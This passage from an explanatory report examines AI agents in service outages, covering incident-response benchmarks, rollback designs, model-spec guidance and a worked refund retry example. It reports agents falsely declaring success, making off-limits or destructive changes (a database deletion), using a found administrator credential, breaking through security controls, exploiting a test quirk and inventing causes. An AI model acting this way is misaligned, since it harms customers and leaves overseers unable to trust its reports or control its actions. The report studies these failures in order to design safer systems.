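In those experiments, agents ran into a fault while working on another task. Some companies now put agents *on call* to deal with faults directly. An engineer on call answers alerts at any hour, finds out what is wrong and tries to restore the service.

### Eleven chats at Microsoft

Microsoft's 24-hour outage on November 12 and 13, 2026, which also silenced the hotel's pool alarm, shows why companies want AI agents to help respond to incidents. Inquisitr's *Microsoft sets one-hour global recovery target after 24-hour outage* (2026) describes internal memos that Reuters reviewed. In one, Jason Henderson, who runs the division responsible, told staff that no incident in Exchange Online's history had affected customers more.

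Another executive, Amanda Silver, compared the engineers' situation to a "fog of war". *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, and that the diagnostic data they needed was spread across separate internal tracking systems. If all the messages were sent within the 24 hours, they averaged nearly eight a minute. Nobody can read at that pace and also investigate, so an engineer in one chat could easily miss a finding in another.

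An agent could read all 11 chats and query every tracking system at once. Microsoft declared a "Code Red", which makes this the division's highest-priority work, and aims to resolve global incidents within an hour. Part of the plan is to deploy more agents that help engineers diagnose problems and search the data. As reported, the plan does not authorize these agents to make repairs.

Faster diagnosis may not be enough to meet the goal, because most of the gateway servers had failed, and restoring that many takes time however early engineers find the defect. An agent that depends on the same infrastructure as the failed service might also be unavailable during the outage. Microsoft listed Teams and its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, among the affected products, though the engineers' own chats evidently kept working.

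### The case for agents on call

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), software developer Boris Tane goes further than Microsoft. He wants agents to respond first and people to step in only when the agents are stuck, and he is building a company around the idea.

Tane argues that because only a person could investigate an alert until recently, teams set their alert thresholds high and ignore weak signals to avoid waking engineers. An agent can look at every signal, even a queue slightly longer than usual for the time of week. Tane also thinks the present arrangement is becoming unworkable because agents now write most code, so live systems change faster than people can work out what broke.

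Under his proposal, an agent closes false alarms and records why. It investigates real problems by testing several hypotheses in parallel and "fixes what it can". It pages an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", and hands over the evidence it has collected.

The essay is ambiguous about how much authority the agent should have. In places the agent makes repairs itself, but Tane also writes that an investigation should always end in a proposed code change, which an engineer accepts or rejects. An engineer would then still have to be awake for every repair. He advises teams to start by giving an agent read-only access and their noisiest alert. The agent would post its findings before any engineer looks, and the team would compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. This is a sensible start, but the noisiest alert is usually a false alarm, so teams would learn little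 from two weeks of agreement about how the agent would handle a serious outage.

Companies that use AI agents as first responders report that they save a lot of time. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds to failures in the company's systems for testing and releasing code. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening, about 44 tests on a new service were not running. The agent traced this to a setting that had changed that morning and judged that it was safe to revert. An employee changed it back, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Salesforce says it has cut response time by 70 to 80 percent for its most common incidents, partly by having agents prepare repairs that a person starts with one click. Both companies sell AI agents and measured their own results. Anthropic says its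 agent is sometimes wrong at first, but does not say how often.

### Hochstein's forecast

Lorin Hochstein, who writes a blog about software failures, replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He agrees that some teams will put agents on call and that the agents will fix many incidents, but he worries about the first complex incident that they cannot fix.

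Tane expects the agent to recognize its limits and page someone. Hochstein fears that it will attempt a repair, make things worse, and try again. In his scenario, people join only after several failed attempts, when the agent finally pages them or someone notices that something is very wrong. They then have to understand both a fault that was too hard for the agents and everything the agents changed. He can imagine "the humans fighting the agents" as the agents keep attempting repairs.

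His first reason is that unexpected behavior by complex control systems has contributed to some of the worst accidents, such as the Air France Flight 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes. His second is that agents behave unlike people. He cites an OpenAI talk about agents that broke through security controls to pursue their goals, which a reasonable colleague would not do. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict, but this is speculative, and a more capable agent might also be better at recognizing when to stop.

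Hochstein's scenario is a forecast with no date or probability. The earlier cases only partly match it. The reports about PocketOS and Kiro each describe a single destructive decision, so there was no series of failed repairs to interrupt. The AWS outage of October 2025 comes closer, because engineers had to turn off an automatic failover that was making things worse, but no agent had a reported role in it.

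### Taking over late

The worry is much older than AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest.

One problem for a person who takes over late is lack of practice. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at running the process by hand. Suppose four engineers share 100 incidents a year, or 25 each. If agents fix 90 of them, each engineer handles only two or three, all of which the agents could not fix. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training.

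An engineer who takes over from an agent also lacks context. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer whom an agent pages during an outage has no such time to prepare, and half an hour would use up half of Microsoft's one-hour goal. Tane answers that the agent will hand over its evidence. That should help, unless the agent has misdiagnosed the fault and selected evidence to match. To give operators the practice that evidence can't provide, Bainbridge suggested regular spells of manual control or time on a simulator. An engineering team could similarly handle some routine incidents without the agent.

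Site reliability engineers still discuss Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at the financial company Chime, echoed its title in a March 2026 conference talk, *The Ironies of AI²*.

Hochstein also relies on the *law of requisite variety*, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Ashby used "variety" for the number of distinct states or actions available. Suppose a system can suffer *D* different disturbances and a controller has *R* different responses. Suppose also that no single response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each outcome can then occur at most once per response, or *R* times in all, so

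number of distinct outcomes ≥ D / R

With 12 kinds of fault and three responses, there are at least four outcomes. If only one of them is a healthy service, the controller can restore service for at most three of the 12 faults. This assumes that a given response has a different outcome for each fault. In practice, a restart clears many unrelated faults, which is why short lists of standard repairs work as well as they do. The law still supports Tane up to a point, because an agent that can respond in thousands of ways can in principle handle faults that a fixed script cannot.

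By the same law, an agent's changes can make the outage harder to handle for the engineer who takes over. If the agent may or may not have changed each of five settings, the service could be in any of 32 configurations on top of the original fault, while the engineer has no more responses than before. The engineer can get back to the original problem alone by stopping the agent and reversing its changes. This requires an exact record of the changes, and it fails if any of them were irreversible.

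### How well agents diagnose and repair

Agents have improved quickly on the early tests. In 2025, agents resolved 11.4 percent of a set of simulated incidents in *ITBench* (Jha et al.). *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reused problems from ITBench and another early benchmark, AIOpsLab, and the best agent repaired 83.3 percent of them. The two figures cover different selections of problems, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain it.

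SREGym contains 90 problems set in live test systems. Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents identified the cause in 38 to 73 percent of runs and repaired the fault in 40 to 79 percent. The best combination did both in 60.7 percent of runs.

The agents repaired 68 to 89 percent of the faults they had diagnosed correctly and 22 to 62 percent of those they had not. Without a correct diagnosis, an agent sometimes recognized a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, or noticed that the failure was continuing and tried something else. These repairs still help customers, but the fault may return if nobody knows its cause.

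The agents did much worse on 13 new kinds of failure. For the three stronger combinations, the share of runs with both a correct diagnosis and a repair fell from about 60 percent on the older problems to between 15 and 28 percent. When a disk was returning intermittent errors, the agents in the runs that Clark and colleagues examined blamed the application's code and never proposed checking the disk. In metastable failures, such as a retry storm, agents usually found the trigger but never identified both components whose interaction kept the failure going. They also tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, even if it was a harmless disturbance the researchers had added as a distraction, and a large outage produces many such anomalies.

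Results also depend heavily on how researchers score the agents. In *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, May 2026), the leading models scored below 50 percent on diagnosis alone. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 repair tasks. To pass, an agent had to restore the service under continuing traffic, leave protected data and settings alone, and make a repair that survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger. The best configuration passed 64.3 percent of the time.

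### Repairs that fail or do harm

A success rate does not show whether an agent that failed changed nothing or broke something else. Fu and colleagues recorded what went wrong in the 1,948 of their 3,000 trials that failed.

| Problem | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not last | 782 |
| The agent declared success before the service had recovered | 756 |
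| The agent changed something off limits | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

Many trials appear in more than one row. The off-limits changes, which occurred in about one trial in seven, are the most worrying for a live service. In 261 of those trials, the agent altered a part of the system unrelated to the fault. Fu and colleagues did not measure how much each change would have harmed customers.

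In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41 percent of these trials still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent stopped while the service was still unhealthy, for example because a backlog had not cleared. In most of the rest, it failed a safety check, often because it had spoiled a correct repair. Some agents, for example, fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it past its safe maximum. Longer reasoning made little difference to the pass rate. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, it rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

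Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a July 2026 test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the problems and the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent. The gap is much larger than the success rates above would suggest, though a mistaken repair is especially likely to do damage in a database.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the same sequence of faults with an agent and with no intervention, a comparison that is impossible in a real outage. They counted the requests that failed or were slow. Each run had about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once.

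Five of nine agents using the model Kimi K2.5 left users between 3 and 51 percent worse off than doing nothing. Only one of nine using GPT-5.6 Luna did so, by less than 1 percent, and the best agent reduced the harm by 23 percent. Each figure averages runs on three applications, so the small differences may be chance. Both models are cheaper and weaker than the best available. A simple rule-based program with no language model also made things worse, by 11 percent, so the danger is not limited to AI.

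No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults while they were active, partly because each fault disappeared by itself after 4 to 12 minutes and an agent could act only once every two minutes. These conditions also favored doing nothing, since waiting always worked eventually. Real faults often last until someone repairs them, and then an agent that makes mistakes may still be better than none. The test is good evidence that a repair agent can do net harm, but weak evidence of how often one would.

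### Undoing a bad repair

One remedy is to reverse any repair that makes things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of four agents that detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair. The first two can only read. The system scores the severity of a state *s* as

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

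where the weights are positive, and a total crash counts as infinitely severe.

Before each repair attempt, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent. No completed attempt can leave the severity higher than it was before, so neither can a series of them.

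Severity may still rise during an attempt. In one example, it rises from 15 to 22 while the agent shuts down a program to update it, then drops to 11, and the change stays in place. In another, the new version is faulty, severity reaches 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. A rule against any temporary worsening would also have blocked the successful repair in the first example. But the guarantee covers only the periods between attempts, so customers would still experience the outage at a severity of 30.

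STRATUS also depends on being able to undo its changes exactly. It rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. A rule like this could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands and that some effects outside the system are hard to reverse. A repair might corrupt data without raising an alert, in which case the severity score would not rise and the change would stay.

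Another assumption is that nobody else changes the system during a repair. That is realistic in a laboratory but not in an outage like Microsoft's, where many engineers may make changes at once. Undoing the agent's mistake could also erase an engineer's repair.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing failed attempts on 13 AIOpsLab problems, using OpenAI's older GPT-4o. STRATUS solved nine problems when it could undo and retry, three when it retried without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. This is the closest experimental support for Hochstein's forecast, because retries rarely worked when the changes from an earlier attempt were left in place. However, the sample is very small, and the full system took an average of 13 and a half minutes per problem, compared with just over a minute for a single attempt.

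STRATUS has done less well elsewhere. It solved nine of 18 ITBench problems, but in eight it took advantage of a quirk of the test, where restarting the failing programs made the fault vanish. When Clark and colleagues ran STRATUS and Claude Code on the same model, STRATUS repaired slightly more faults, 78.5 percent against 75.6. With distractions added, STRATUS fell to 61.1 percent, while Claude Code was almost unchanged at 76.3. Undoing a repair therefore does not make up for pursuing the wrong fault. But these rates do not measure the damage left by failed attempts, which the undo is supposed to limit. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) recommends making agents' actions reversible, but notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

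### Permission to look and permission to act

An agent with read-only access can't carry out a bad repair, but it can recommend one. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which the weakest model gave a made-up, implausible cause in 40 percent of its reports. An engineer may believe a wrong answer, as happened at Meta and Amazon, and one who has just woken up is poorly placed to check it. Still, the engineer has a chance to catch the mistake before anything changes.

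Authority to act saves the time the agent would spend waiting for that engineer. Suppose acting at once saves *t* minutes if the repair is right and adds *m* minutes if it is wrong, and let *q* be the probability that it is wrong. Acting shortens the outage on average if

(1 − q) × t > q × m, or equivalently q < t / (t + m)

If a person would take 10 minutes to respond and a wrong repair would add two hours, the agent should act only if it is wrong less than about one time in 13. Few of the agents in these tests are that reliable. If a dependable undo cuts the added delay to five minutes, the agent should act even if it is wrong almost two times in three. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores lost data, but they show why it makes little sense to give an agent authority over all repairs or none.

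Diagnosis is most of the work in some incidents and very little of it in others. When engineers are searching through scattered data, as they were at Microsoft, a read-only agent may provide most of the benefit. When a known fault needs the same restart every time, finding the cause takes seconds, and most of the delay comes from waking someone up.

Anthropic divides the work roughly along these lines. Its on-call agent mostly proposes code changes for an engineer to review and release, and the starter kit it offers other companies is read-only. A separate agent can turn a new feature up or down for a share of traffic while watching for errors, which is a narrow and easily reversed action. However, that agent runs with its creator's permissions, which may allow much more than the job requires, as the credential at PocketOS did.

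An agent can also find it hard to judge in advance whether a repair is reversible. During the Exchange Online outage, the service moved traffic away from the failed gateways. An agent might have thought this safe because it could move the traffic back, but moving it back would probably not have revived any gateways that the extra load had brought down.

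## How an agent should behave during an outage it did not cause

An on-call agent's job is to restore a failed service. Most agents that run into an outage have a different job, such as answering customers or booking travel, and can't repair whatever has broken. They still have to decide whether to keep trying, what to tell people and whom to alert.

### What existing guidance covers

A chapter in Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), written for human responders, recommends putting one person, the incident commander, in charge of the whole response to an incident. Only an operations team changes the system, and someone else sends regular updates to the people affected. In the chapter's fictional example of a badly run incident, an engineer tries a well-meant fix without telling the colleague in charge and makes the outage much worse. An agent that attempts a repair on its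 own initiative would be making the same mistake.

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a description of how their models should behave. Both are too general to serve as instructions for an outage, but several passages apply. According to *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic wants its model Claude to tell the user if it cannot find a real fix for failing code, instead of rigging the tests to pass. Anthropic also wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to comply when Anthropic asks it to pause. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty. That is usually sensible, but less so during an outage, when many faults leave no clear evidence. In Kraishan's experiments, agents missed about two in five of the plausible but wrong answers their tools returned.

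OpenAI released a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Under the new version, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that models should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

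In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to prefer steps that are easy to reverse and disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. Before an irreversible step, a model might back up the current state or do a trial run, and might also record what it did and how to undo it. If a task needed more authority than the user had given, the model had to ask. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. The new one keeps the principle about side effects, but OpenAI moved it from a level nobody can override to one a user can. This matters in an outage because a user who tells an agent to keep trying cannot consent on behalf of the failing service's other customers.

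In the table below, the last column is inference.

| Source | Stated | Inferred for an agent in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Google's book | Only the operations team changes the system | An agent with another job should not attempt a repair unless the incident commander assigns it one |
| Askell and Carlsmith | Claude should consider the interests of people it is not working for | It should limit the load it puts on a service that others share |
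| OpenAI, 2025 version | A model should seek approval before going beyond its agreed authority | It should ask before switching to another account or provider |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | Sub-agents must respect stop-work requests | A stop order has to reach every agent working on the task |
| Newsroom America, on the 2026 version | A model should be truthful about its uncertainty | It should admit that it doesn't know whether a payment went through |

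### A procedure

The following steps are for an agent whose task depends on a service that has stopped working properly.

1. Check a source that does not depend on the service. A timeout can mean that the service is down, that the agent's own network is down, or that a server is merely slow, and each calls for a different response. The source could be a test from another network or a status page on separate servers. A status page with no warning proves little, since Google's first notice in June 2025 came about an hour late.

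2. Reduce demand. The agent should drop optional requests, stop starting sub-agents and wait longer between attempts. Its own requests rarely matter, but it cannot see how many other agents are sending the same ones. If the fault turns out to be minor, the agent has lost only a few minutes.

3. Save work in progress where it will survive a restart. The record should separate actions that succeeded, actions the agent has not started, and actions whose result is unknown. If it leaves out the unknown ones, whoever resumes the task will probably either skip them or do them twice.

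4. Avoid irreversible changes. During an outage, an agent often lacks the readings it would normally use to check its assumptions, so it is more likely to be wrong. If an irreversible action truly cannot wait, a person should decide.

5. Report separately what the agent observed, what it infers and what it does not know. "Three requests timed out after 12:03" is an observation, and "the payment service is down" is an inference. An engineer who can tell them apart can reject a wrong inference and still use the observation.

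6. Escalate once, through the incident lead. If an incident is already open, the agent should add its information there instead of paging someone again. Escalating once means keeping one request open until a person acknowledges it, which may take several messages through different channels.

7. Resume gradually. A service that has just returned may have a long queue or only part of its normal capacity. Agents should first settle the actions whose results are unknown, and start new work only while errors stay rare.

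The steps can conflict. For example, saving work requires a storage system, which may be what has failed. An agent in this position should keep what it can locally, and its operators should avoid restarting it until it has saved that work elsewhere.

### Five thousand refunds

Suppose a large retailer has 5,000 agents processing refunds. Each agent normally sends one refund every 50 seconds, or 100 a second in total, and the payment service can handle 150 a second. Each is a partial refund of $20 on an order of more than $100.

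At noon the service stops responding. Within about a minute, every agent has sent a refund, waited 10 seconds and received no reply. The service paid 3,000 of these refunds before it failed completely, but the confirmations never arrived, and it did not pay the other 2,000. No agent can tell whether the service paid its refund.

The outage lasts another 10 minutes. The number of requests the agents send in that time depends on their retry policy.

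| Policy | Total requests in 10 minutes | Average per second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, for comparison | 60,000 | 100 |
| Immediate retry after each 10-second timeout | 300,000 | 500 |
| Backoff, with waits of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds | 25,000 | 42 |
| Backoff with a shared limit of one request per second | 600 | 1 |

When agents retry immediately, each makes 60 attempts. If the service then returns at full capacity with an empty queue, it receives 500 requests a second but can handle only 150. After about four seconds, a new request therefore has to wait more than 10 seconds, and the retry storm sustains itself.

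The service still pays the requests that agents have given up on, because nothing marks them as duplicates. In its first minute back, it makes 9,000 payments of $20, although only 2,000 customers are still owed one, so the retailer loses $140,000. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid would not help, because even four of these payments total less than the price of the order.

Backoff removes most of the extra requests. But an agent's waiting time depends on how long its requests have been failing, not on how much traffic the service can handle when it comes back. If the service came back able to handle only 30 requests a second, the next round of retries could arrive at about 100 a second and overload it again.

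With a shared limit, the agents take turns, and all of them learn that the service is back when one request is answered. The retailer can then raise the limit to 10 requests a second and double it every minute while timeouts stay rare. At that rate the agents settle all 5,000 uncertain refunds in three minutes and 10 seconds. By then about 80,000 new refunds are waiting. Sending them all at once would overload the service again. If the agents instead send 140 a second, just below the service's capacity, they catch up in a little over half an hour.

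#### How the key prevents a second payment

The shared limit protects the service but does not prevent double payment. If each agent resent its refund once, even slowly, 3,000 customers would receive $40 instead of $20. Checking with the service whether each refund went through before resending it would prevent most of these double payments, but Li's proof shows that checking alone cannot be safe when a request may still be on its way.

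An idempotency key solves this. Before the first attempt, the agent's software creates a key from the refund's own record number, saves it and sends it with the request. Every retry carries the same key. The service looks it up and does one of three things:

- If the key is new, the service records it, makes the payment and stores the result.
- If the key has a stored result, the service returns that result and pays nothing.
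- If the key belongs to a payment still in progress, the service replies that it has not finished.

The agents therefore resend all 5,000 requests. The service returns the stored confirmation for 3,000 of them and pays the other 2,000. Each customer receives $20.

The service has to record the key before it pays. Otherwise, if it crashed just after paying, a retry could pay again. If it crashes after recording the key but before paying, the key will have no result, and the service has to check the key against its payment records.

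Keys can fail in other ways. If a model generates a new key for each attempt, the service treats each attempt as a new refund, so ordinary software should attach the key instead. A key based on the order number would wrongly block a legitimate second refund on the same order. A backup payment provider would not recognize the first provider's keys, so an agent should never send it a refund whose status is unknown. Services eventually delete old keys, and a retry after that would issue the refund again. If the payment service doesn't accept keys, agents should hold the uncertain refunds until someone has compared them with the service's records.

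#### What the agents tell people

The same message can be accurate for every customer: "I sent your $20 refund at 12:01, but the payment service has not confirmed it. I don't know yet whether it went through. Please don't request it again. We will email you once we have checked." Telling everyone "your refund has failed" would be false for 3,000 of the customers, and "your refund is on its way" would be false for 2,000. The promise to email is safe only if the retailer has saved the list of uncertain refunds.

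The agent should ask customers not to make a new request, because that would create a new record with a new key, and the service would treat it as a separate refund. The agent should also not name a cause or a repair time unless the retailer has published one. Once the service confirms a payment, the agent can tell that customer plainly that it went through.

The incident lead needs one message from the whole fleet. In it, the agents could report that 5,000 refunds have timed out since noon, that a test from another network also failed, that the payment service therefore seems to be down, and that nobody knows how many refunds went through. If the agents instead sent 5,000 separate questions, answering them at one minute each would take a person 83 hours.

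### Where the procedure runs into trouble

An agent can safely hold a refund because a refund can wait, but stopping can be dangerous when the agent is driving a car. In San Francisco, the stalled robotaxis blocked an ambulance. OpenAI (2025) told models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict, and Askell and Carlsmith describe stopping at Anthropic's request as rarely harmful. Both positions are probably right for an agent that writes text or code.

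An agent in the physical world needs a safe way to stop that its designers have chosen in advance. A car, for example, might pull over at the nearest place out of the traffic lane. The agent has to be able to stop this way without the service that has failed. A car that needs permission from remote staff before it can pull over has no safe way to stop when those staff are busy.

Agents can also ask for help too often. OpenAI warned in the 2025 version that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. In an outage, many agents usually have the same question, so software can combine the duplicate requests and send one answer to all of them. Waymo now does something like this when its staff mark a whole region as blacked out. But a wrong answer also reaches every agent. If the incident lead decides that the refunds are safe to resend, it would be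 wise to resend 50 before the other 4,950.

An agent that tries too hard not to bother people can leave a danger unreported. The chlorine alarm at the hotel pool went out by email, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the system checked whether anyone had received it. When lives are at risk, an agent should keep trying different channels until a person answers, even if this means sending extra messages. It should also take any safe local action, such as stopping the chlorine pump. A system can also send a short "all is well" message every few minutes, so that people can tell the channel is broken when the messages stop.

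#### One agent and thousands

Waiting a minute before retrying is considerate when one agent does it, but 5,000 agents doing so would send about 83 requests a second, more than the retailer's payment service could handle at half its normal capacity. If the service can spare *S* requests a second for *N* agents, each should send no more than *S*/*N*. An agent normally knows neither number. Other sensible rules, such as trying a backup provider, checking the status page or telling a person, can also cause overload when thousands of agents follow them at once.

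Choosing at random helps somewhat. Suppose that the agents cannot communicate with one another and want about one of them to alert the incident lead. If each does so independently with probability 1/*N*, they send one alert on average, but often they send none. More generally, if each sends an alert with probability *k*/*N*, the average number of alerts is *k* and the probability of silence is

(1 − k/N)^N ≈ e^(−k)

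When *N* agents notice the same outage, each can alert the lead with probability *k*/*N*. With a *k* of 1, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody sends an alert. With a *k* of 5, that chance drops below 1 percent, and the lead receives about five messages instead of 5,000. This only works if the agents know roughly what *N* is. A shared incident record is better while it is available, because the first agent can open an incident and the others can add to a count. The random rule is a reasonable fallback if the record goes down too.

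### What restarts do to saved work

The third step of the procedure works only if an agent can save its work, and many can't. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a popular framework. All run in *containers*, packaged environments that a hosting platform can stop and replace at any time. Of the 265 systems that need to remember something between requests, 37.4 percent lose it in a restart and 41.5 percent lose it when the platform replaces the container.

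These figures come from reading the code and settings. Mastouri and colleagues then ran 12 of the systems and restarted, stopped or replaced parts of them. Fourteen of the 16 failures they had predicted occurred. The sample consists of public projects that use one framework, and a payment company's agents may save their work more carefully.

Of 56 systems that pause to wait for a person's decision, 23 lose the paused task in a restart. An agent could correctly stop and ask for approval, but a restart could erase the task before anyone answered. The person might then approve it and reasonably assume that the agent had carried on.

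A system may save its work and still be unable to finish it after an interruption. Of 61 systems that run tasks in the background, 54 cannot resume an interrupted task, even though 28 of those 54 save their state. When tasks did resume in the tests, the agent repeated the interrupted step. If that step is a refund, the customer may be paid twice unless the retry carries the original key. The software must therefore save each refund's key outside the agent's memory or be able to rebuild it from the refund's record number.

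### Judgment or hard limits

A company can train an agent to follow this procedure or build restrictions into the *platform*, the software and services through which the agent acts. The usual restrictions are narrow permissions, rate limits and a control that stops every agent at once.

Askell and Carlsmith make a good case for relying on judgment. Situations often arise that a rule's writers didn't anticipate, and a model that learns a rule without its reason may generalize it badly. For example, an agent trained to stop whenever a tool fails might start giving up over trivial errors. Rate limits have a similar weakness. They count requests regardless of purpose, so they might delay a fire alarm as well as a newsletter. Judgment is also the only protection against an agent explaining a fault incorrectly, since permission settings can't ensure that an explanation is true.

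But they also write that clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious or individual judgment may not be robust enough. Both conditions often hold in an outage, because mistakes can spread quickly and agents have missed many faults in experiments. Even a very capable agent also cannot judge the total load from its own failed requests, whereas the platform can measure it directly.

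Recovery controls have some experimental support. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tested software that classifies a failure and chooses among eight responses, including retrying, repairing the request, switching tools, escalating and stopping. The software limits its attempts, time and cost, and checks the result afterward. On 100 tasks with deliberately introduced faults, it succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 94.5 percent for software that only retried and 93.8 percent for software that made a whole new plan.

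The advantage over plain retries was larger when the software had only one recovery attempt, with 94.0 percent of tasks completed against 85.3 percent. This is encouraging because agents should make few attempts during an outage. However, the main test used simple scripted tools and no live model, and the researchers chose both the faults and the responses meant to fix them. The scores also don't measure the effect on other users of the failing service.

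OpenAI relies on both a model's judgment and controls on its actions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* emphasizes good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't cover. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users set for dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's developer post on running persistent agents also lists sandboxing, automatic review and a distinct identity for each agent. During an outage, distinct identities would let a service measure how much of its load came from agents and slow them down before turning people away.

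Platform limits still depend partly on the agent respecting them. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, agents with restricted access sometimes used an administrator's credential they had found. An agent could similarly get around a rate limit by giving work to sub-agents with their own allowances. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec says models should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. If the agent and its sub-agents shared one allowance for the whole task, the rate limit would hold even when the model did not comply.

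Stop controls are necessary but can be too slow. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, which left little chance for a person to notice and stop it. A stop control can end a retry storm, which lasts for minutes or hours, but only narrow permissions or a required delay can prevent a single destructive command.

Load limits and bans on irreversible actions belong mainly in the platform, where a user or a mistaken agent cannot waive them. Choosing a safe place to stop and wording a report have to depend more on the agent's judgment, because they vary too much for fixed rules.

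A badly designed stop control can cause harm. LangGraph's production server allows 180 seconds for running tasks to finish after a stop order. In all eight deployments where Mastouri and colleagues could check this setting, the container platform would force the server to quit after 10 seconds. If the retailer stopped its 5,000 agents this way while payments were in progress, it could create thousands more refunds of unknown status. A safer control would first block new refunds, then give each agent time to save the key and status of its current refund before shutting the agent down.
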